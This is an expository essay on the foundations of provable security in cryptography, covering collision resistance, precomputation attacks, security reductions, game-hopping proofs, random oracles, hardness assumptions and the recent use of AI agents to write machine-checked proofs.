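No single hash function can be secure against every efficient attacker. A hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short string, 256 bits long for the standard function SHA-256. People usually sign the hash of a message rather than the message itself. This is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other. But collisions must exist, since there are 2²⁵⁷ strings of 257 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. For any colliding pair there is a very short program that prints it, and that program is an efficient attacker with advantage 1. Users are protected because nobody knows how to write the program. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, calls this problem the "foundations-of-hashing dilemma".

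The problem arises because SHA-256 has no key that the challenger can draw after the attacker is fixed, as it does in an encryption game. The traditional solution is to define a large family of hash functions and let the challenger pick one at random and announce it. An attacker with a stored collision for one member of the family is then unlikely to meet that member. Rogaway finds this unconvincing as a description of practice. The US standards agency NIST published SHA-1, an earlier hash function, without any sign of having drawn it at random from a family, and people who attack SHA-1 want a collision in that particular function.

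Restricting the claim to uniform attackers also works, provided the hash function has a version for every output length n. One finite program can store collisions for only finitely many lengths. A non-uniform attacker can receive a collision for each length as its advice, so it still wins every time.

Neither solution covers a single function such as SHA-256 as people use it. Rogaway therefore proposes that theorems give an explicit procedure for turning an attacker against a protocol into a collision finder. The usual theorem states only that if an efficient attacker exists, then an efficient collision finder exists. This is useless for a fixed hash function, because the collision finder exists in any case. For signatures on hashes, the procedure takes the message on which the attacker forged a signature. If its hash equals that of a message the signer had already signed, the two messages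 are a collision. If not, the attacker has forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Anyone who can break the protocol can therefore either find a collision or break the signature scheme, and people believe nobody can do either. The strongest version requires only that someone can use the attacker, which might be a sealed device or even a brain, without knowing how it works.

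Bernstein and Lange object that nobody has defined "explicit". A definition must cover the proofs cryptographers write but exclude a procedure that ignores the attacker and prints a collision it has stored. They doubt that any definition does both.

### Attacks that cost more to find than to run

The same problem affects ciphers with secret keys, where it is less obvious. Concrete security depends on whether an attacker with a given running time exists, and Bernstein and Lange show that there are attackers far faster than the conjectures allow. Their results rely on standard heuristic estimates rather than full proofs.

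In a simple attack that needs no advance work, the attacker obtains the encryptions of two fixed blocks, feeds them into the old hash function MD5 and outputs the first bit of the result. For a random rearrangement of all possible blocks, this bit is 1 almost exactly half the time. For AES, each of the 2¹²⁸ keys gives a 0 or a 1, and these bits behave like 2¹²⁸ coin tosses. That many tosses typically miss an even split by around 2⁶³, which gives the attacker an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁵. This is tiny, but far larger than the small multiple of 2⁻¹²⁸ that Bellare and Rogaway's conjecture would allow for so little work.

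The serious example uses an idea that Martin Hellman published in 1980. A function f takes a key, encrypts a fixed block under it, and slightly changes the result. Keys and blocks are both 128 bits long, so the output can serve as the next key. Starting from each of 2⁴³ different keys, someone applies f 2⁴³ times in a row and stores only the start and end of the chain. The table has 2⁴³ entries but covers nearly 2⁸⁶ keys. To find a secret key among these, the attacker obtains the encryption of the fixed block under that key, uses it to compute f of the secret key, and keeps applying f until it reaches a stored end. It then recomputes that chain from its start and finds the secret key just before f of the secret key.

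An attacker using one table finds the key with a probability of roughly 2⁻⁴². With about 2⁴³ such tables, each made with a different version of f, the attacker succeeds with high probability after about 2⁸⁶ steps. The conjecture limits the advantage for that running time to around 2⁻⁴². However, preparing the tables takes at least as much work as trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. Bernstein and Lange find a similar attack on P-256, a widely used standard for public-key cryptography, which takes about 2⁸⁶ steps to run and 2¹⁷⁰ to prepare. The best attack on P-256 without preparation takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

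None of this endangers users, but it shows that the definition counts the steps needed to run an attack and not the steps needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange argue that overestimating attackers can do harm, because users have to choose between systems. Suppose the best attack on one system takes 2⁶⁰ steps to run but 2³⁰⁰ to find, while the best attack on another takes 2⁷⁰ steps to run and anyone can find it. The definition ranks the second system as safer, although only the second is in any danger.

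They recommend two changes. The first is to measure an attack by the area of its chip multiplied by the time it runs, so that using a lot of memory counts against it. A chip with room for 2⁴³ table entries also has room for roughly 2⁴³ small circuits that each test keys. In 2⁴³ steps these circuits test about 2⁸⁶ keys, as many as the table covers, so the table gives no advantage. The second change is to count an attack only if a small program can print it using limited resources. This excludes the precomputed tables and gives a workable definition of collision resistance for hash functions with very long outputs, perhaps a megabyte. Defining collision resistance for SHA-512, whose output is 512 bits, remains an open problem.

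The second change, a limit on program size, might exclude attacks that real attackers could carry out, since large groups of people have already written gigabytes of software. Bernstein and Lange respond with a thought experiment in which a short program simulates a world large enough for intelligent life to evolve, then sets its inhabitants to work on the cipher. If this is possible, a small program could produce even an attack that took a civilization to discover, though the simulation might be too slow to matter.

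They advise against returning to uniform attackers, because that would exclude precomputed tables only by giving up security claims about particular systems. A claim about programs that attack RSA at every key length does not establish how secure 3,072-bit RSA is. Putting 3,072 into the formula allows precomputed tables again, because a uniform program may contain a table for that one length.

### Limits other than total computing time

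Cryptographers can also limit queries alone and leave computing time unlimited. The slides *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* include a result of this kind that Victor Shoup proved in 1997. The attacker has to find a secret exponent x from gˣ in a group with N elements, and it can multiply elements only by asking an oracle. After T queries, its chance of success is at most about T²/N. For a group the size of P-256, with N close to 2²⁵⁶, 2⁸⁰ queries give at most about 2⁻⁹⁶. The theorem needs no hardness assumption, but it pays for this by restricting the attacker's method: an attack that exploits the way in which group elements are written down falls outside it. (A limit on selection pressure, meaning how many candidates an optimizer can compare, has some similarity to a limit on queries.)

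Sequential time, the number of steps taken one after another, matters when the attacker has many machines. A million computers can share a search through 2⁸⁰ keys and finish about a million times sooner. Other computations do not seem to divide like this. When a number is squared modulo N a trillion times in a row, each squaring depends on the result of the last, and nobody knows a substantial shortcut without the prime factors of N. Cryptographers use this to build time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done the squarings. The honest receiver can eventually solve the puzzle, and so can an attacker, so the security claim has to limit the attacker's sequential time.

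Quantum computers are the main challenge to the idea that polynomial time means the same thing on every machine. Peter Shor's algorithm factors numbers and finds secret exponents in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody knows how to do either in polynomial time on an ordinary one. If "efficient" includes quantum algorithms, RSA, P-256 and Goldwasser and Micali's original encryption scheme are insecure. Quantum computers weaken ciphers such as AES much less. Lov Grover's quantum search finds a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but most of those steps have to run in sequence, so a million quantum computers would speed it up only about a thousandfold. A 256-bit key brings the number of steps back to about 2¹²⁸.

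## How a reduction turns an attack into a solution of a hard problem

A reduction turns any successful attacker into an algorithm that solves a hard problem by running the attacker as a subroutine and using its output. If no efficient algorithm can solve the problem, then no efficient attacker can succeed, even with an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

*An introduction to provable security* (Stebila, 2014) begins with hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, which cut a message into blocks and feed them one at a time into a small function h, together with h's previous output. The last block includes the message's length. Suppose an attacker finds two different messages with the same hash. A solver can always use them to find a collision in h, meaning two different inputs that give the same output. It computes both hashes and compares the calls to h, starting from the last. The final outputs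 are the same, so if the inputs to the last call differ, they are a collision. If those inputs are the same, the outputs of the previous calls must be the same too, and the solver moves back a step and compares again. Because the messages differ, it must find a collision at some step.

In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a collision in MD5, and by 2014 the best attack took only about 2¹⁸ operations. The theorem is still true, as Stebila points out, but its premise is false here because collisions in MD5's version of h are easy to find.

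The solver in such a proof treats the attacker as a black box. It chooses the attacker's inputs and reads its outputs, but never inspects its program. In most proofs the solver must also simulate the challenger convincingly without the secret key, because an attacker that wins the real game may do nothing useful in a poor imitation of it.

### One proof in full

The encryption scheme that earlier lost to an attacker with decryption requests makes a good example, because the proof that it is IND-CPA secure is short. Let F be a function that takes an n-bit key k and an n-bit input and returns n bits. To encrypt an n-bit message m, the sender picks a random n-bit string r and sends

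(r, F_k(r) ⊕ m),

where ⊕ is bit-by-bit addition. The receiver computes F_k(r) and adds it again to recover m.

The assumption is that F is a pseudorandom function, which means that its outputs look random to anyone without the key. The comparison is with a truly random function f, whose output on each input is an independent random string. With n = 8 there are only 256 keys but more than 10⁶¹⁶ functions from 8-bit strings to 8-bit strings, so F_k is far from being a typical function. It only has to look like one to an efficient algorithm. Let D be an algorithm that can query an oracle, which is either F_k with a random key or f, and then outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

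Adv_PRF(D) = |Pr[D outputs 1 with F_k] − Pr[D outputs 1 with f]|,

and F is pseudorandom if this is negligible for every PPT algorithm D.

Now take any attacker A in the IND-CPA game that makes at most q encryption requests. The proof in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* builds D around it as follows:

1. When A asks for an encryption of m, D picks a random r, queries its oracle at r, adds the answer to m, and returns the sum with r.
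2. When A submits m₀ and m₁, D tosses a coin to get b, picks a random string r\*, and encrypts m_b in the same way.
3. D answers any later requests as in step 1.
4. When A outputs its guess b′, D outputs 1 if b′ = b and 0 otherwise.

If the oracle is F_k, A is playing the real game, although D does not know the key. Call A's probability of winning p. If the oracle is f, A is playing against an imaginary scheme that uses a random function, and wins with some other probability p′. D outputs 1 exactly when A wins, so

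|p − p′| = Adv_PRF(D).

The last step is to bound p′. If r\* differs from the strings in all the other ciphertexts, f(r\*) is a random string that A has never seen used. The message is then encrypted with a one-time pad, so A can only guess. If r\* matches one of those strings, A can recover f(r\*) by adding the message it submitted to the ciphertext it got back, and then decrypt the challenge. Each of the q strings matches r\* with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance of any match is at most q/2ⁿ. Even if A wins whenever there is a match, p′ differs from ½ by at most q/2ⁿ.

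Therefore |p − ½| ≤ Adv_PRF(D) + q/2ⁿ. Doubling both sides gives

A's advantage = |2p − 1| ≤ 2·Adv_PRF(D) + 2q/2ⁿ.

With n = 128 and q = 2⁴⁰ requests, the last term is 2⁴¹/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁷. Trevisan (2009) halves this term in *Notes for Lecture 5*, because A would have been right half the time even without a match.

The first term matters much more. For functions with 128-bit keys and inputs, Trevisan gives as a typical conjecture that no algorithm of complexity up to 2⁶⁰ has an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰. Under this conjecture, the first term could be as large as 2⁻³⁹. Almost all the remaining doubt about the scheme is about F, and D turns any better attack on the scheme into an attack on F.

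### Sequences of games

The proof used three games: the real one, one with a random function, and one in which the challenge gets a fresh one-time pad. Shoup recommends organising longer proofs in the same way. Such a proof starts with the real game, makes one small change at each step, and ends with a game in which the attacker's chance of winning is easy to calculate. Some steps replace one object with another that no efficient algorithm can tell from it. Other steps make a change that matters only if some unlikely event occurs, and "bridging" steps rewrite a game in an equivalent form.

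The steps that depend on an unlikely event use the difference lemma. Suppose that events A and B coincide unless a third event E occurs. Then

|Pr[A] − Pr[B]| ≤ Pr[E].

The cases without E contribute equally to both probabilities and cancel. This leaves the difference between Pr[A and E] and Pr[B and E], both of which lie between 0 and Pr[E].

The lemma is useful if the sender uses AES for F. Under a fixed key, AES rearranges the set of all 128-bit blocks, so two different inputs never give the same output, whereas a random function can repeat an output. Both a random function and a random rearrangement can be simulated by drawing a random block for each new input. The function keeps every draw, while the rearrangement redraws if the block has already appeared, so the two behave identically unless two draws match. Among q draws there are fewer than q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability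 2⁻¹²⁸. With q = 2⁴⁰, the chance of a match is at most about 2⁻⁴⁹.

The complete sequence for AES with 2⁴⁰ requests is then:

| Game | Source of the pad for the challenge | Largest change in the attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AES with a secret key | – |
| 1 | A random rearrangement of the blocks | The solver's advantage against AES |
| 2 | A random function | About 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| 3 | A fresh random string | 2⁻⁸⁸ |

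In Game 3 the attacker wins with probability exactly ½. Adding up the changes in its winning probability between games and doubling the total shows that its advantage in Game 0 is at most twice the solver's advantage against AES, plus about 2⁻⁴⁸. The step from a rearrangement to a function adds far more to this bound than the possible repetition of r\*.

### The hybrid argument

Some proofs need many similar steps. Suppose a public-key scheme is secure when the attacker sees one challenge ciphertext, but a server will encrypt t messages. In the new game, the attacker submits t pairs of messages, receives encryptions of either all the first messages or all the second messages, and must say which were encrypted.

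The proof defines games H₀, H₁, …, H_t. In game H_i, the first i ciphertexts contain second messages and the rest contain first messages. H₀ and H_t are therefore the two cases the attacker has to tell apart. Write P_i for the probability that it outputs 1 in game H_i. Then

P_t − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_t − P_{t−1}).

If t is 4 and the probabilities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.70, the total difference is 0.20 and the average step is 0.05. The solver has no information about which steps are large, so it picks one at random. It submits the message pair for that step as its own challenge, uses the public key to encrypt one message from each of the other pairs, and copies the attacker's answer. Its advantage is the average step, which is 1/t of the attacker's.

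This is called a hybrid argument, and the composition theorem for protocols used the same idea. Shoup notes that when the number of steps grows with the security parameter n, it is not enough to show that each step makes a negligible difference. Suppose the difference made by step i were 1 at n = i and 0 everywhere else. Each step's difference would be negligible, but with n steps the total would be 1 at every n. Choosing the step at random avoids this problem, because the hardness assumption then applies to a single solver with a single negligible bound.

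### Tightness

A reduction is tight if the solver does about as well as the attacker in about the same time. The hybrid argument loses a factor of t. If the server encrypts 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, and no solver of the relevant running time has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰, the proof limits the attacker's advantage only to

2³⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻³⁰.

The solver's limit of about one in 10¹⁸ has become a limit of one in a billion for the attacker. If the solver's limit had been 2⁻³⁰, the attacker's would have been 1, which rules out nothing. To get the attacker's limit back to 2⁻⁶⁰, the designer needs a problem on which solvers have an advantage of at most 2⁻⁹⁰, which usually means longer keys and slower encryption.

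Statements about polynomial time do not reflect this loss, because a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible. The loss does not show that a better attack exists, because the true limit may be 2⁻⁶⁰ or below and the proof may be too weak to establish it.

### Running the attacker twice

Since the attacker is an algorithm, the solver can save the attacker's state, let it continue, then restore that state and give it a different input. Cryptographers call this rewinding. It lets the solver extract a secret from answers that individually reveal nothing.

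Claus Schnorr's identification protocol is the standard example. It uses a group with a prime number p of elements, all of them powers of g. The prover has a secret x and publishes y = gˣ. To prove knowledge of x, the prover picks a random u and sends a = gᵘ. The verifier replies with a random number c, and the prover answers with z = u + cx modulo p. The verifier checks that gᶻ = a·yᶜ.

Suppose an attacker can pass this test for a given y. The solver runs it until it has sent a, saves its state, sends c and receives z. It then rewinds the attacker, sends a different number c′ and receives z′. Both answers use the same u, so subtracting them gives

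z − z′ = (c − c′)x modulo p,

and the solver can work out x. With p = 11, for example, the answers might be 6 to c = 2 and 5 to c′ = 5. Then 1 = −3x modulo 11, so x = 7. Anyone who can reliably pass the test can therefore compute discrete logarithms, which means finding x from gˣ. The real verifier meets the prover only once for each a, so it cannot do the same to an honest prover.

Schnorr's signature scheme replaces the verifier's random number with a hash of the commitment a and the message. The usual proof models the hash function as a random oracle, a random function that everyone can query. The solver supplies the oracle's answers, so it can rewind the forger and change an answer. But the forger may make many queries, and both runs have to end in a forgery that relies on the same query. According to the forking lemma of Mihir Bellare and Gregory Neven, a forger that succeeds with probability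 ε after q hash queries gives a solver that succeeds with probability roughly ε²/q. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰ and q = 2⁴⁰, the solver's probability of success is about 2⁻⁶⁰, so this reduction is very loose.

Rewinding is also awkward to formalise. Tuma, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *VCVio*, formalise it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They record the interaction and replay it to bring the attacker back to the same point, so they need no access to the attacker's internal state. They used this method to prove the forking lemma and the security of Schnorr signatures. The method assumes that the attacker runs on an ordinary computer. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a quantum attacker's answer may disturb the attacker's state, so proofs against quantum attackers need other methods.

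### A reduction between two assumptions

A reduction can also connect two hard problems. In the key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, one party sends gᵃ, the other sends gᵇ, and both compute the shared key gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper has to find gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ, which is the Diffie–Hellman problem. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can solve this problem by finding a. It is much harder to prove the converse, that anyone who can solve the Diffie–Hellman problem can compute discrete logarithms.

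Zhou (2026) proved this in *A Little Advice Suffices* for every group with a prime number p of elements, provided that the solver receives some advice. A single algorithm works for every p, using an advice string of at most 30⌈log₂ p⌉ + 12 bits that depends only on p. Given p, the advice, gᵃ and an oracle for the Diffie–Hellman problem, the algorithm finds a in expected time polynomial in log p. The same advice works for every group of size p, every generator g and every a. For a 256-bit prime, the advice is at most 7,692 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

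The method goes back to Bert den Boer and Ueli Maurer. Multiplying gᵃ by gᵇ adds the exponents, and the oracle multiplies them, so the solver can do arithmetic with a while a remains hidden in the exponent. It uses this to make a plus a known random number the coordinate of a point on a curve. The solver then has to find the hidden point's position in the curve's group, which is easy if the size of the group has only small prime factors. For example, in a group of size 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the solver can find the position's remainder for each factor separately, with at most 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17 comparisons rather than 210. The four remainders determine the position, which reveals a.

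The advice describes a suitable curve. Maurer had to assume that such curves always exist. Zhou proved that they do within a wider class of curves, using a result that OpenAI published in September 2026 about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. Zhou developed the proof in dialogue with two Claude models. The models wrote the first draft, and Zhou then checked each step.

The theorem therefore supports the Diffie–Hellman assumption only if discrete logarithms are hard even for solvers with advice. Without advice, the reduction must also find a suitable curve, so it takes more than polynomial time, though still much less than trying every exponent. The advice helps less than the precomputed tables that Bernstein and Lange described, because it depends only on the size of the group.

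The reduction is far from tight. Its proved running time grows as (log₂ p)¹⁰³, which is 2⁸²⁴ for a 256-bit prime, ignoring constant factors. The best known algorithm for computing discrete logarithms in such a group takes about 2¹²⁸ steps without any oracle. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis lowers the exponent from 103 to 39, which still gives 2³¹². Using an oracle that is right on only a fraction ε of inputs multiplies the running time by about 1/ε⁴. Zhou therefore says the result has no bearing on concrete security at the sizes people use. The result also covers only the problem of computing gᵃᵇ, while many schemes, including ElGamal encryption, need the stronger assumption that nobody can tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group.

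### The case against provable security

In 2011 Neal Koblitz, Alfred Menezes and Igor Shparlinski called such a polynomial-time reduction a "holy grail" that "seems a long way off". Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes were by then the best-known critics of provable security. Their *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often had limited relevance to cryptography and led to misleading papers.

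One of their complaints was about loose bounds. In a simple signature scheme based on RSA, the signature on a message is the e-th root of its hash modulo N. The solver gives the forger the number whose root it needs as the answer to one hash query, and succeeds only if the forgery uses that hash. This makes the solver's chance of success smaller than the forger's by a factor equal to the number of hash queries, perhaps 2⁶⁰. Jean-Sébastien Coron reduced this factor to roughly the number of signatures the forger requests, perhaps 2³⁰. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang then removed almost all of the loss by having the signer add a single bit to each message before hashing. For each message, the solver arranges to know the signature for one value of the bit and uses its number as the hash for the other. The forger cannot distinguish the two, so its forgery uses the solver's number about half the time.

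Koblitz and Menezes found it hard to believe that one extra bit makes forgery harder in practice. If it does not, the factor of 2³⁰ came from a weakness in the proof rather than in the scheme, and designers who choose schemes by the tightness of their proofs may be making trade-offs that add no security.

They also pointed to faulty proofs, with OAEP as their main example. Shoup found the gap in its 1994 proof only in 2001, after the scheme had become a standard. The original argument covered attackers that request decryptions before seeing the challenge, but not those that also request them afterwards. The repaired proof for RSA is loose because the solver has to run the attacker twice and succeeds with about the square of the attacker's probability, so an advantage of 2⁻³⁰ becomes about 2⁻⁶⁰. In another case, Hugo Krawczyk left a check on incoming public keys out of his key-exchange protocol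 HMQV because the proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes found an error in the proof, along with attacks that the check would have stopped.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt "ridiculous" to have to answer such claims. He defended rigorous analysis as the field's proper method and accused the critics of misunderstanding the aims of theoretical work. When Koblitz repeated the criticism for mathematicians in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007, Katz called the article "snobbery at its purest" in a letter to the journal. Boaz Barak, Krawczyk and Avi Wigderson also wrote letters.

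Katz and Lindell explain in their textbook that a security proof is always relative to a definition and an assumption. To break a scheme that has such a proof, an attacker must either exploit a difference between the definition and the real world or solve the problem that was assumed to be hard.

This is a good answer to the complaint about loose bounds. Even a loose reduction turns an efficient attack on the design into an efficient attack on the underlying problem, although its numbers may be useless for choosing key lengths. The argument does not answer the complaint about faulty proofs, since a wrong proof may leave a third way to attack the design. OAEP supports both sides. The precise definition let Shoup find the gap in the proof, and the scheme itself survived, but for seven years people relied on a theorem that nobody had proved.

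### Proofs that a computer checks

Errors of this kind have kept appearing. In 2020 Kudinov, Kiktenko and Fedorov found a flaw in the tight proofs for two signature schemes, SPHINCS+ and XMSS. XMSS was already a standard, and NIST later chose SPHINCS+ for standardisation. AI models now find such errors too. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that a Google model found that a construction by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev did not meet the definition their proof relied on, so the reduction failed. Guan and Yogev added a note to their paper saying so. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 found an attack on the encryption scheme KINDI that uses decryption requests, and the attack exposed an error in the scheme's published proof.

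Shai Halevi complained two decades ago that cryptographers "generate more proofs than we carefully verify". One remedy is to write the proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. *Machine-Checked Security for XMSS as in RFC 8391 and SPHINCS+* (Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues, 2023) gives a tight proof for XMSS checked this way. *A Tight Security Proof for SPHINCS+, Formally Verified* (Meijers, Barbosa and colleagues) does the same for SPHINCS+ with EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for security games.

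Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Formal Proofs for Cryptography*, teach an EasyCrypt version of the encryption proof above. They write the game, the oracle and the solver as short programs. Any encryption attacker can be plugged into the solver, and EasyCrypt checks that the solver's output has the same distribution as the result of the game. Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026), in *Game Hopping in Lean*, go further by storing the whole sequence of games as a mathematical object. A general theorem then converts this object into one solver for each assumption and a bound on the attacker's advantage. The bound multiplies each solver's advantage by the number of times the proof uses its assumption, which makes any loss of tightness explicit.

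Until recently, the main obstacle to formal proofs was the labour. Writers of informal proofs may call two games "clearly" equivalent, but in a formal proof they have to show it line by line. In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) estimate that the formal proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme that protects web traffic, took experts a few person-months. More than ten experts worked for one or two years on the proof for ML-KEM, a new standard for exchanging keys.

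ShannonProver uses AI agents for most of this work. A person writes the specification, which contains the scheme, the game and the assumptions. One agent then proposes the intermediate games and the statements to prove about them, and others search for the proofs. If a proof attempt fails, the first agent may split the statement or change the games. Given only the specification and the main theorem, the system completed the proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305 in about five hours for about $420. Claude Opus 5 working without the system's special tools needed eight hours, and the older Opus 4.8 failed. The agents often made mistakes, but EasyCrypt rejects any invalid step, so the mistakes could not end up in the finished proof.

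Other projects connect the proof to the software that people run. Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues linked a verified implementation of XMSS to a machine-checked security proof in *Completing the Chain* (2026). In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic software, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of program code.

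A proof assistant checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people meant. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), human reviewers found that an AI-written protocol computed a key from both parties' secret strings, although neither party had both. Like most such tools, the system of Dziembowski and colleagues also does not verify that the solver runs in polynomial time. Someone has to check this separately, because a solver that tries every key would not show that the scheme is secure.

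The security proof of *libshrincs* (2026), a signature library intended for Bitcoin, had a more serious mistake in its assumptions. Language models wrote most of the proof, about 13,400 lines, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it. The theorem bounds a forger's advantage in terms of six assumptions about hash functions. Late in the project, while writing a guide for human reviewers, the developers discovered that four of the six were false as written, because a two-line program could break each of them with probability 1. The proof contained no logical error, but its bound placed no limit on forgers. The developers corrected the assumptions, and say they can't guarantee they have found every mistake in the definitions. Reviewers can leave the proof steps to Rocq, but they still have to read a few hundred lines of games, assumptions and theorem statements.

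## What hardness assumptions rest on, and how AI has tested them

The false assumptions in *libshrincs* came from writing mistakes and were easy to expose. A serious hardness assumption, such as that no efficient algorithm factors the product of two large random primes, is harder to judge, because nobody has found such an algorithm or can prove that none exists.

### Why a proof would settle P versus NP

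Almost all cryptography needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Formally, a function f that is efficient to compute is one-way if, for every PPT algorithm A, the probability

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)]

is negligible when x is a random n-bit string. A does not have to find x itself, because any input with the same output will do.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If P and NP were equal, no function would be one-way. Given an output y of a function f, an attacker would ask whether some input starting with 0 produces y. This question is in NP because anyone can check such an input by computing f, so the attacker could answer it in polynomial time. If the answer is yes, the attacker sets the first bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. It then keeps the bits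 it has found and repeats the question for the next one, so a 128-bit input takes 128 questions.

Anyone who proved that a single one-way function exists would also prove that P and NP differ, which theorists have been trying to do since 1971. The question was still open in late October 2026, according to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026). If P and NP differ, that guarantees only that some problems in NP have some hard instances. A one-way function also needs instances that are hard nearly every time and that someone can generate together with their solutions. Public-key encryption seems to need even more, since nobody knows how to build it from an arbitrary one-way function.

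A few guarantees need no such assumption, including those of the one-time pad and Shoup's theorem about attackers that can only query a group. Adi Shamir's secret sharing is another example. It splits a key among, say, five people so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it, however much computing power they have. Each of these guarantees has some other limitation, such as needing very long keys or trusting that no three of the five people will collude.

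### Hard instances and random instances

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on almost all instances drawn at random in a specified way. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because users draw their keys at random and each user's key must be hard to break.

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 knapsack scheme relied on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. For example, if the list is 3, 5, 11 and 20 and the total is 25, the answer is 5 and 20. An efficient algorithm for every instance of this problem would prove that P equals NP. But the scheme used only instances with a hidden structure, which the receiver needed to decrypt messages. In 1982 Shamir found an efficient algorithm for those instances.

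For some problems, worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. Suppose an algorithm finds discrete logarithms for only 1 per cent of the elements in a group with a prime number of elements. Someone who needs the logarithm x of a particular y = gˣ can pick a random r and compute y·gʳ = gˣ⁺ʳ. This is a uniformly random element of the group, so the algorithm finds x + r with probability 1 per cent, and subtracting r gives x. This takes about 100 attempts on average. Within a single group, discrete logarithms are therefore either hard for nearly every element or easy for all of them, though the argument does not establish which groups are hard.

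In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved a result of this kind for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. He showed that an algorithm that solved random instances of one lattice problem could be used to find approximate solutions to another problem on every lattice.

### Assumptions that someone could refute

Moni Naor asked in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) how anyone could demonstrate that an assumption is false. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs later used a version of his idea in which an assumption is falsifiable if it takes the form of a game with an efficient challenger who can tell at the end whether the attacker has won. For factoring, the challenger multiplies two random primes and checks the attacker's answer by multiplying the factors it returns. A successful attacker can then refute the assumption in public, even if nobody understands how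 the attack works.

The "knowledge of exponent" assumption does not have this form. An attacker receives g and h = gᵃ and has to output a pair (u, uᵃ). The obvious method is to choose r and output (gʳ, hʳ). The assumption is that no essentially different method exists, meaning that for every efficient attacker that outputs such pairs, an efficient "extractor" that sees the same inputs and random choices can output r. Refuting this would require an attacker for which every extractor fails, and a challenger can't check that by playing a game with the attacker.

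Gentry and Wichs proved in 2011 that the usual kind of security proof, a reduction that uses the attacker as a black box, cannot base some guarantees on a falsifiable assumption unless that assumption is already false. Their result covers succinct non-interactive arguments, in which a prover convinces a verifier with a single message much shorter than the evidence for the claim. They assumed that some problems are very hard and allowed a cheating prover to choose the false claim after seeing the system's public parameters.

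The proof imagines a cheating prover with unlimited time, which outputs false claims with convincing short arguments. Because the arguments are short, this prover can choose them so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from true claims with honest arguments. An ordinary efficient program can produce the true claims and honest arguments. Suppose a reduction used the unlimited prover to win the assumption's game. The reduction and the challenger are both efficient, so if the ordinary program took the prover's place, the reduction would still win almost as often. The reduction and the program together would then be an efficient algorithm that wins the game, so the assumption would be false. The proof needs an efficient challenger, so it does not apply to unfalsifiable assumptions such as knowledge of exponent. Many designers of succinct arguments rely on such assumptions or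 on random oracles.

### Random oracles

Bellare and Rogaway proposed the random oracle model as a general method in 1993. The designer proves a scheme secure with a random oracle, a random function that everyone can query, and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function such as SHA-256. The security proofs for OAEP and Schnorr signatures use this model. No theorem justifies the replacement, because SHA-256 is a short public program and a random function has no short description.

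Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) that replacing the random oracle with a real hash function can completely break a scheme's security. A simplified version of their example adds one instruction to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer treats m as a program and runs it for a limited time with m as the input. If the output equals the oracle's 256-bit answer to m, the signer publishes the secret key.

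With a random oracle this instruction is harmless. Writing m fixes the program's output on m, and the oracle's answer matches that output with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so even after 2⁸⁰ attempts the chance of a match is at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶. If SHA-256 replaces the oracle, the attacker can submit the code of SHA-256 as the program. The outputs then always match, and the attacker gets the secret key after one request. The same attack works for other hash functions that finish within the signer's time limit, and the full construction removes that restriction.

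No sensible designer would add such an instruction, and Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result meant, so they wrote separate conclusions. Canetti considered the model a bad abstraction, Goldreich would keep it only as a sanity check, and Halevi saw less reason to give up a method that had worked well in practice. In 2025, *How to Prove False Statements*, by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, brought the problem closer to practice. It showed how to "prove" a false result in a standard type of succinct argument by choosing a computation that contains the hash function. A proof in the random oracle model therefore covers attackers that treat the hash function as a black box, but not those that exploit its program.

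### What failed attacks are worth

The main evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have long tried and failed to refute it. Steven Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that people have studied factoring for about 350 years.

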